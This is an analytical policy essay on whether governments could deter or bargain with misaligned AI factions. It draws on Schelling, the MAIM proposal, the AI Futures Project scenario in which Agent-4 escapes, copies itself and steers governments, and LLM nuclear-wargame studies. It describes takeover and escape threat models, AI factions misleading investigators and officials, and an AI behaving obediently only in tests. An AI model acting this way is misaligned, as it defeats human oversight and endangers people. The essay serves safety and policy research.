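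Ultimatums are even less believable. Schelling argues that someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless another person moves will not be believed until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. He describes a film in which a pirate holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where some money is hidden. The captive stays silent, because a dead man cannot reveal the hiding place. A government trying to recover a hospital network would have the same problem if the network's software now ran in the data centres the government threatened to destroy.

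Slow pressure suits such demands better. Schelling writes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force when they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. A government could do much the same to data centres on its own territory by cutting their power one site at a time and restoring it when the faction complied. Backup generators would delay the effect, and the faction might attack the grid in return, but the government could stop or reverse the pressure at any point, which it could not do with a nuclear strike.

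### Whether the AI would know where the line was

An AI faction would probably understand the words of a threat. The government's problem would be choosing a line that the faction could not get round. MIRI lists three requirements for such a line:

- The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it.
- The deterrer can monitor it.
- The deterrer can communicate it clearly.

The demand "Do not take over the world" fails the second requirement, because a takeover may have no visible starting point. "Do not shut down the national grid" is much better, since everyone would notice a breach. The government would still have to find out who was responsible, though, and a faction might gain control of a country without shutting down its grid.

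In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the demand for exact red lines by arguing that vague ones can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly which attacks would qualify, and no rival has taken down the American grid by cyberattack.

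This is one of the closest real precedents for a nuclear threat against an AI faction, because a faction would probably attack through computer networks too. But it is weak evidence, because rivals may have left the grid alone out of fear of other consequences or because they had nothing to gain, and the threat was aimed at governments with cities of their own. An AI faction could also test a vague limit with hundreds of small intrusions, some of which might look like the work of its rival.

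The threat also has to reach whoever makes the faction's decisions. A faction may consist of many copies of an AI, some on isolated machines or working for people with their own plans. If one copy did what the government had forbidden without the others' agreement, the government would have to decide whether to punish them all. The prospect of collective punishment would give the copies a reason to police one another, but they could do so only if they could communicate and had enough time.

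### Whether holding back would be safer

Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if he also believes that stopping will save him. A government would find it hard to make this promise to a misaligned AI, because once people knew it was misaligned, they would want to shut it down whether or not it attacked. If the AI expected to be shut down either way, it would have no reason to choose restraint.

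Preparations for a strike could make this worse. To return to the invented numbers, an AI that values not acting at 0.27 is deterred by a threat that reduces the value of its bid to 0.24. But suppose it also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will strike even if it does nothing, and that this would cost it the same 40 per cent of its prospects. Not acting is then worth:

0.27 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.2376

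This is slightly less than 0.24, so the AI would attack. Schelling warns of the same effect among states, where an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike first and quickly.

An assurance can become more convincing over time, because each day that the faction leaves the grid alone and the government leaves the faction alone gives each side some evidence about the other. A faction that has obeyed an ultimatum is harder for the government to reassure, because after giving up one network it may expect a demand for the next.

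In some cases no assurance would help. Schelling notes that coercion works only if the two sides' interests are not absolutely opposed. If an AI could achieve its goals only by killing everyone, it would gain nothing from a government's restraint, and the government could only try to destroy it.

### Deterring states from building superintelligence

The best-known proposal for deterrence over advanced AI concerns states, not AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect major powers to sabotage any rival that seems close to building a *superintelligence*, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If each state expects to be sabotaged, none will try to build one. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

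The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation where each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that AI projects are easy targets because their hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most steps on the escalation ladder therefore need no nuclear weapons.

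Critics have attacked almost every part of the proposal:

- The line. MIRI argues that AI research becomes more automated by small degrees, so no single moment clearly justifies an attack, and that the final stage might go too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put that stage at months or years.
- Observation. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), considers it harder for states to see each other's progress than the proposal assumes.
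- Effect. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst has seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI programmes but did not stop them.
- Incentive. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, a state that halted its own project would lose about as much as one that suffered sabotage, since either way it would lose the programme.

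The RAND objection applies to the bottom rows of the table, where not acting is worth so little that even the certainty of a strike may not deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if a state pressed on, because the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down.

Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make nuclear weapons relevant again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, concedes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic missile attacks. It calls that situation dangerously unstable.

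An AI faction would be harder to deter than a state, even if MAIM worked as intended:

- A state that gives up its superintelligence project still has its territory, its people and its other sources of power. An AI that gives up its bid may face deletion, so the RAND objection applies to it with more force.
- MIRI observes that states are often risk-averse, and might abandon a project that was likely to fail even if the gamble were favourable on average. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would take the gamble.
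- Sabotage is meant to stop an AI project before it is finished, but a faction already exists and can copy itself.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that MAIM also requires security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from spreading to non-state actors, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. If a faction has escaped, security was too weak to meet the first requirement. MAIM might therefore help prevent a conflict between AI factions, but it helps much less once one has begun. Governments could still try to deter the states in which the factions run.

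### A faction inside a nuclear-armed state

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 gains protection by persuading governments to run it. After the United States and China have both shut it down, it releases its weights on the internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, saying it can protect them from American domination. More than a dozen governments, including those of nuclear-armed Russia, India and Pakistan, refuse American inspection and begin to use it. Deep-2 already has great influence in China.

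The host's threat to retaliate against a nuclear strike would be easier to believe than the attacker's threat to carry one out. China's leaders, for example, would be in the position of Americans defending California. Washington would have to persuade the faction that it would risk nuclear war to destroy some computers. If the AI in the worked example reduced its estimate of the chance of a strike from 50 per cent to 5, its bid would be worth:

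0.30 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.294

The threat would then change its decision only if not acting was worth between 0.294 and 0.30, which is almost never.

A host country without nuclear weapons might have an ally that has promised to use its own to protect it, which is known as *extended deterrence*. Such promises are meant to protect countries, but one could end up protecting an AI faction running there, possibly without the ally knowing the faction was present.

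In the AI Futures Project's story, governments make nuclear threats that help the AI factions Agent-4 and Deep-2. Iran attacks an American AI company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. People still control the weapons, and neither AI has broken into any country's nuclear command system. The AIs benefit because they have influenced the advisers and fears of the people in control. Elara-3 advises the American government to take the threats seriously, arguing that the AIs behind them do not fear retaliation as human leaders would.

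That advice leaves out the difference between the faction and the government hosting it. Russian and Chinese leaders would still have to give the launch orders, and they would fear retaliation even if Agent-4 did not. A government could therefore try to deter the host instead of the faction, because the host must worry about its cities, its voters or party officials, and its own survival. It could also offer the host incentives. In the story, the United States expels the diplomats of governments that run Agent-4 and restricts trade with them, and it reserves 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. Many governments accept, but the most suspicious refuse.

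Pressure on a host government works only while it can still shut down the faction's machines. If the faction runs the country's air defences and writes its leaders' briefings, the leaders may be unable or unwilling to give up the faction. A foreign government would have to judge from outside which was true, probably while the faction was trying to mislead it.

The nuclear-armed states could weaken this protection by announcing together that none of them would shield a faction or retaliate for an agreed strike against one. They would need more trust than they have today, and each would have to let the others verify what was running in its data centres. They would also have to agree on which AI systems were misaligned. In the scenario, American tests find that Agent-4 probably is, but Chinese experts, quietly steered by Deep-1 (the earlier version of Deep-2), suspect that Washington shut it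 down for refusing to serve American ambitions.

With two factions, each state might see a threat against the faction on its territory as support for the other. If faction A ran mainly in the United States and faction B mainly in China, China would see an American threat against B as an attempt to help A win. Even if the United States wanted to restrain both factions, it could show this only by putting similar pressure on A, whose data centres are mostly on American soil.

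## Testing the judgement against simulated crises

The worked example of deterrence uses invented numbers because nobody has measured how an AI would weigh a nuclear threat against the value of holding back. The nearest evidence comes from simulations in which AI models made choices in nuclear crises, and from others in which people decided how to respond to an attack by rogue AI agents.

### A nuclear tournament between AI models

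In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

On every turn, both models moved at the same time. Each assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not the numbers used to score them. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five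 points won the game. A nuclear-level action also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action by up to three steps. Only the model that had the accident was told it was one.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent, while King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. The paper's count is ambiguous because it includes every action at or above the step for a tactical strike, and two of the higher steps are only threats of a strategic attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice when accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it.

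### How often threats worked

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27 per cent.

Payne also counted responses to 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents this as the rate after nuclear use, but the paper gives lower figures for that, 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

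Eight of the 30 steps involved a concession, even if only a symbolic one, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

These results would discourage a government hoping to deter an AI, but they do not show that threats are useless. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the 27 per cent success rate mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model that often bluffed. Claude followed through more consistently on its 34 threats, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 29 per cent. There is also no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. Threats helped if opponents would otherwise have de-escalated 10 per cent of the time, but made matters worse if that figure was 40 per cent. The scoring also discouraged retreat, because a model that backed down while its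 opponent did not would lose territory.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force but lost every match against another model, because its opponents learned that it would not use its weapons. Human governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, and an AI faction that knew this might conclude that these governments would not use their weapons either.

### What a deadline changed

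Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a final turn between turns 12 and 20. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight deadline games. It reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one deadline game, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the final turn and chose a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games, compared with all six without one.

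GPT-5.2's change fits the worked example, in which an AI that expects to lose everything by waiting is very hard to deter. An AI faction's deadline could be a planned shutdown or the opening of a rival's new data centre.

However, the deadline games also had more alarming stories. One told both sides that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that only decisive nuclear action could save them. Another warned that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

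### Other tests of language models

Similar simulations came before Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two wargames from 2024. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, in rare cases to nuclear use. In the other, by Lamparth and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

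Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI then ran a much larger test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

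These models were far less willing to use nuclear weapons than Payne's, but unlike in his tournament, each question stood alone, with no opponent and no territory to lose. When the researchers added pressure by saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

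The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings, including each model against itself, so most combinations occurred once or not at all. A second tournament could have turned out quite differently.

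*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows the effect of framing even more clearly. It tested nine models on the last move of a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons. The instructions said that launching would win immediately, without retaliation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Because the opponent could not retaliate, the experiment measures restraint, not deterrence.

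GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Lead a state against another model, with no deadline | Reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of games |
| Lead a state against another model, with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Recommend one of five responses to a described crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
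| Choose the last move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

Anyone who had seen only one of these tests could have called the same model cautious or reckless.

### Why the models are weak stand-ins for a faction

A model that lost a game lost no computing power, copies of itself or future opportunities. The tournament therefore cannot show whether a misaligned AI guarding its own future would be much more careful, or would take greater risks because it expected people to delete it.

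The models were also playing characters. The instructions described one state's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of high risk, so some of the aggression came from following those instructions. Models have also learned from a great deal of Cold War writing about strategy, and may reproduce how strategists describe a crisis.

Payne's simulation also differed in that both states had nuclear weapons, so a threatened model could respond with its own. If only humans could release nuclear weapons, a threatened faction would have to give way or respond in other ways, such as attacking power grids or hospital networks. None of the three studies tests how it would choose.

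The results count against the hopeful assumption that models trained to be helpful and harmless will back down when someone threatens them with nuclear weapons. They are otherwise weak evidence, in either direction, about how an AI faction would behave.

### Officials facing a rogue AI

The main evidence about the human side comes from RAND, where Vermeer studied nuclear bursts as a weapon against a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. One run had only one official, and another had no analysts.

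The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

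The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter Chinese moves elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, ideally including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation.

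Some steps made sense whoever was guilty. The players favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action.

Once they knew AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The AI never communicated with them, and they said they needed to understand its motives better before they could talk to it. A government in that position could not make a useful threat, because it would not know what the AI wanted or whether the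 AI had received the threat.

RAND designed the exercise to find gaps in American preparation, and Smith and colleagues describe the discussions without counting votes. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether a president would carry out a nuclear threat. Its clearest finding is that a response depends heavily on knowing who attacked.

### Threatening the right faction

The RAND players had only one rogue AI to identify, and the organisers told them the answer after a week. With two factions at war, a government would have to work out which was responsible while both tried to mislead it. Each faction could use the other's known methods, attack from machines in the other's data centres, or damage some of its own systems to look like a victim. Each would probably offer evidence against the other, and investigators might find the guilty faction's evidence just as convincing.

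Knowing which model had done the damage might not show which side was responsible, because if a company's model had escaped and split into groups with different aims, copies of it could be on both sides. Investigators would also have to rule out an accident or a person using a copy of the model. The RAND players asked for better tools to establish who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate.

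Threatening the wrong faction does harm beyond wasting a warning. In the worked example, a faction valued a bid for control at 0.30 and holding back at 0.27. A 50 per cent chance of a strike that would remove 40 per cent of its prospects cut the value of the bid to 0.24, so the threat deterred it. That calculation assumed the government would always blame the right faction.

Suppose instead that the government identifies the attacker correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise blames the other faction. Suppose also that faction A expects B to attack if A does not. If A attacks, its chance of being struck falls to 35 per cent:

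0.30 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.4) = 0.258

If A holds back, it still has a 15 per cent chance of being struck for B's attack:

0.27 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.2538

Attacking is now slightly better for A, although the government has the same weapons and is just as willing to use them. Mistaken blame weakens the threat because a guilty faction may escape punishment and an innocent one may be punished.

A government could reduce this problem by matching the severity of its response to its confidence. It could cut the power to suspect data centres while it investigated, but require much stronger evidence before a nuclear strike. Gathering that evidence would take time, and a faction that knew the standard could try to finish its takeover before investigators reached a conclusion.

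### What a better test would look like

A more useful test would put people and AI systems in the same simulation. Two AI factions would compete for computing power, while officials held the only nuclear weapons and received incomplete and sometimes false evidence about who had attacked. Organisers could build on existing plans. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to trace an attack quickly, and Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios as the models so that researchers can compare their answers.

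The organisers would need to run the same crisis many times with no threat, with a threat alone, and with a threat plus a promise to leave a faction unharmed if it held back. They could measure how much the threat affected the factions' behaviour and whether the promise added to its effect. They should also vary what a faction could expect from waiting. If the reasoning in the worked example is right, threats should work best on factions with fairly good prospects and fail against those facing certain shutdown. Separate runs could vary the government's record of carrying out earlier threats.

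Giving the AI a real stake would be harder. Researchers could train a model inside an isolated simulation to pursue a long-term goal, and let strikes on its simulated data centres permanently reduce its ability to achieve that goal. The model's choices would then depend on what it had learned to pursue rather than on a description of a fictional leader. Such training might also teach it to resist threats, so the researchers would have to keep it contained and avoid reusing it.

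A capable AI might recognise a simulated crisis as a test. If it wanted people to believe that threats controlled it, it could back down every time in the simulation and behave differently in a real conflict. Defiance in a simulation would therefore be more informative than obedience.

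## Deciding what could be offered to one faction against another

A government that doubts its nuclear threats would work can try to offer a deal instead. If two AI factions are at war, each would like humans to use the weapons on its behalf, or at least not to use them for its enemy. How much a faction would give in return depends on how much the help changes its prospects and on whether it trusts the deal.

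### What human help would be worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Factions A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100, such as control of the world's AI chips, and each has a 0.5 chance of winning. Human help would raise one side's chance to 0.6 and lower the other's to 0.4. For now, suppose the war destroys nothing.

| What humans do | A's chance of winning | Value to A | Value to B |
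|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| Stay neutral | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Help B | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |

A would concede up to 10 for the help of humans who would otherwise stay neutral, and up to 20 to have them on its side instead of B's. B would concede the same. A government could let them bid against each other until the offers came close to 20, but the winner would then have about 60 − 20 = 40, the same as the loser. If neither had bid, each would have kept 50. The factions therefore have a reason to agree not to deal with humans.

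War also destroys part of what the two sides want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a "costly lottery" for what remains. Suppose this war would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. Each faction can then expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, while a settlement leaves the full 100 to divide. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than war.

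The factions would thus gain a total of 20 by settling. Human help would now be worth less, because A could expect 48 with humans on its side and 32 with them on B's, a difference of 16.

Humans could still influence the terms of a settlement. If they had promised to fight for A should the talks fail, A could hold out for 48 and B for only 32. Splitting the remaining 20 evenly would give A 58 instead of 50. A would gain from the promise even without any fighting, but only if both factions knew of it and believed it before they settled.

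Nuclear help also destroys some of the prize. Suppose the strikes destroy another 10, leaving 70. A could then expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 if humans struck on its behalf and 0.4 × 70 = 28 if they struck on B's, compared with 40 if they stayed out. A would therefore offer at most 2 for a nuclear strike on B but up to 12 to prevent one on itself. With these numbers, governments could demand more for restraint than for help.

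How much A would have to concede also depends on how many governments could help it. If two of the nine nuclear-armed states could provide the same help, A could play them off against each other and concede little more than the less demanding one asked for.

### Four things to offer

Governments could make four main kinds of offer, listed here in order of how much they would give up.

| Offer | What the faction gains | What humans could ask for | Who can break the deal |
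|---|---|---|---|
| Staying neutral | Safety from nuclear strikes, and no human help for its rival | Working power, water, food supply and hospitals | Either side, at any time |
| Promising to strike the rival if it attacks | Some protection against the rival | Inspections and limits on computing power | Humans, by failing to strike; the faction, by provoking or faking an attack |
| Sharing release | A veto over some weapons, or a part in using them | Locks and guards that stay under human control | Humans, by using other weapons; the faction, by getting round the locks |
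| Handing over weapons | A nuclear force of its own | Almost anything, if the faction delivers it first | The faction, once it has the weapons |

### Staying neutral

Humans give up the least by offering neutrality, because they keep every weapon and can change their minds. It also suits demands where people can check compliance every day, such as leaving the power grid alone. If the faction broke its promise, the government could withdraw its own, so neither side would have to trust the other for long.

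Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. If A runs on machines in the United States, American power stations supply its electricity, and B might treat that as help. Cutting off the power would help B instead. A government could say it would keep supplying both factions as it did before the war, but this would favour the faction that started with more data centres in that country.

Neutrality also leaves the outcome to the factions. Once one faction wins, human neutrality loses its value because humans have no rival left to side with. A government that wanted to keep its leverage would have a reason to help whichever side was losing, to prolong the war. Both factions could foresee this, and neither would offer much for the support of a government that planned to switch sides.

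### Promising to strike the rival

A government could promise to destroy faction B's data centres if B attacked faction A's. This would be extended deterrence with an AI faction in place of an ally, and America's allies have long doubted such promises. *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) explains that an ally can see it would be irrational for the United States to keep its word if doing so brought nuclear retaliation on American cities. South Koreans ask whether Washington would "trade Los Angeles for Seoul".

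Betts describes two opposing fears that an ally may have. One is *abandonment*, in which its protector fails to defend it, and the other is *entrapment*, in which its protector drags it into a nuclear war it does not want. South Korea feared abandonment in the 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and it briefly researched nuclear weapons. It stopped the research after Washington insisted, reaffirmed its commitment and dropped some of the planned withdrawals. In recent surveys, up to 76 per cent of South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons.

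An AI faction would have even more reason than South Korea to fear abandonment. South Korea and the United States have been allies for more than seventy years, while the humans promising to defend A might be glad to see both factions destroyed. If A thought they had only a one-in-four chance of keeping their promise, help worth 10 would be worth 2.5 to it.

The United States made its promises to defend Europe more believable by keeping troops there for decades. A government could copy this by stationing technicians in A's data centres, so that an attack by B would kill the government's own citizens. The technicians could also inspect the machines, which might be more useful than anything A had promised, but A could take the technicians hostage.

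The main danger for humans would be entrapment. A could secretly attack B and then call for help when B hit back, or it could damage one of its own sites and blame B. The government should therefore promise to act only after its own investigators had confirmed who attacked first. The investigation would slow the response and make the promise less useful to A, but without it A could effectively choose when the government went to war.

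### Sharing release

Under shared release, a weapon can be used only if two parties agree. NATO has the best-documented example. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* that the American bombs in Europe were at six bases in five countries. Some of these countries have aircraft and pilots to deliver the bombs in a war. NATO describes American control of these weapons as absolute.

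Chatham House explains that under this "dual-key" system, both the United States and the host country must authorise use. American personnel then unlock the bomb's permissive action link, and the host country's pilots have full control of it until delivery. Either government can stop this bomb from being used, but the host cannot stop the United States from using its other weapons.

In the 1950s, allies had much more control over American nuclear weapons than the rules allowed. In 1959 an American congressman found a British officer holding both keys to a Thor missile, although each country was supposed to hold one. Betts reports that President Eisenhower wanted European allies to control the weapons in practice, with American custody little more than a legal title. The congressional investigators whose findings led to the first coded locks worried that a disturbed individual, a group of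 rebellious officers or the host government itself might seize the weapons.

If faction A had custody of a bomb, A itself could be the danger, like the host government in the investigators' warning. Once humans unlocked the bomb for use against rival faction B, A could send it somewhere else. Humans would then have no more control over it than the United States has over an allied pilot after take-off.

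In the early 1960s NATO spent several years discussing another way to share, a "multilateral force" of missile ships that the allies would own jointly and staff with crews from several countries. The allies could not agree on who would give the order to fire. If every country had a veto, the force might never be able to act, and the United States would not give up its own veto. The force would also have been too small to replace the American arsenal, which the United States could still have used alone.

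Betts concludes that no arrangement can fully satisfy both partners. *Positive control* is the assurance that one can fire a weapon, and *negative control* is the assurance that one can prevent its firing. If either partner can fire without the other's consent, the other lacks negative control. Betts considers the present NATO system mostly symbolic, but thinks the symbol has some political value among allies.

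A misaligned AI would probably concede little in exchange for symbolic shared control of nuclear weapons. If it could not fire them without human consent, it would gain only a veto over their use, and humans could still strike it with other weapons. A veto over every weapon that could reach the AI's data centres would matter, but humans would then give up their nuclear threat against it. Sharing control would also reveal to the AI how the locks and procedures worked.

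Other nuclear-armed states might object too. While negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States assured the Soviet Union that it would never give up its veto over its own weapons. If one government gave an AI faction a share in its arsenal, the others would have good reason to treat that as a threat.

### Handing over weapons

A faction would gain the most from receiving working warheads, the means to deliver them and the codes, and it could promise a great deal in return. But the handover would end the humans' leverage. In the first example, human help was worth 10 to A because A could not get it anywhere else and humans could withdraw it. After a handover, A would have that advantage whether or not it kept its promises, and it could threaten human cities with the weapons.

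If humans agreed to give warheads to faction A, faction B would have reason to attack before they arrived, or to demand some for itself. If humans armed both factions, the factions could deter each other and would no longer need humans for nuclear force.

Humans could try to keep some control by handing over warheads but withholding the codes. The faction would then be in roughly the position Ukraine was in after the Soviet Union collapsed.

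### What Ukraine got for its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn and Bunn (2020), in *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, report that the United States later helped dismantle 176 missile complexes and 44 bombers and move some 2,000 strategic warheads to Russia. Moscow kept operational control throughout, but by mid-1993 many of the missile troops in Ukraine, including units that guarded the warheads, had sworn military oaths to Ukraine.

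According to a declassified American chronology at the National Security Archive, a Russian official told the US embassy in May 1993 that Russia had removed the flight codes from all air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases. Moscow did not rely on the oaths or the existing codes.

Accounts differ on how close Ukraine came to having usable weapons. Experts cited by the Kyiv Independent say Ukraine lacked the launch codes and could only store the weapons, at considerable expense. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), which relies on research by George Bogden, a fellow at Columbia Law School, cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and gained full control within 12 to 18 months. Budjeryn and Bunn also think Ukraine could have developed what it lacked relatively quickly. These views are compatible, since a country that cannot fire a weapon today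 may still be able to learn how.

That possibility was part of Ukraine's leverage. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb*, Ukraine intended before independence to get rid of the weapons but later claimed to be their rightful owner. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would take all the warheads, compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them and join in giving security assurances, according to the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

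Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling missiles and housing former nuclear officers. It had also asked for legally binding security guarantees, which the United States refused to give. On 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum instead. Under the text in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), they undertook to:

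- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons were used
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies
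- consult if any question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum did not require the United States, Britain or Russia to defend Ukraine. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine by 1996. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. The United States and Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia also refused to attend the consultations that the memorandum called for. Budjeryn and Bunn put the death toll of the war in the east at 13,000 by early 2020. Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022.

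Ukraine had given up its warheads permanently, while Russia could break its promise at any time and had a veto in the UN Security Council, which was supposed to respond. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary who worked on the disarmament, still thought in 2019 that Ukraine had made the right choice. Keeping the weapons might have isolated Ukraine, and nobody can know whether they would have deterred Russia. But although Ukraine received the fuel and the money, Russia broke its promise about its future behaviour.

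Humans who traded weapons for an AI faction's promises would be taking the same risk, and no court or alliance could punish the faction for breaking them. They should ask for things they could check at once and keep, such as the location of B's hidden machines or the return of a water network to human engineers. A promised share of the world after A's victory would depend entirely on A's goodwill.

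Withholding the codes would protect the weapons only for a while. An AI faction with physical custody might get past the locks in much less than 12 months, or might fail against weapons that disable themselves when tampered with. A government could not find out which without handing the weapons over.

### Why a good bargain can still fail

Ukraine's bargain failed twenty years after the signing. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines why two sides might fail to reach a bargain even when both would prefer one to war. He expects disagreement about who would win, rapid changes in power, and the lack of natural limits to the fighting to make a bargain harder to reach. He considers a war between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power, with no third party. He accepts that his model would not apply to an AI so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

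To see how disagreement prevents a deal, suppose again that war would leave 80 of the 100. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it demands at least 0.7 × 80 = 56. B thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it demands at least 0.6 × 80 = 48. Together they demand 104, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

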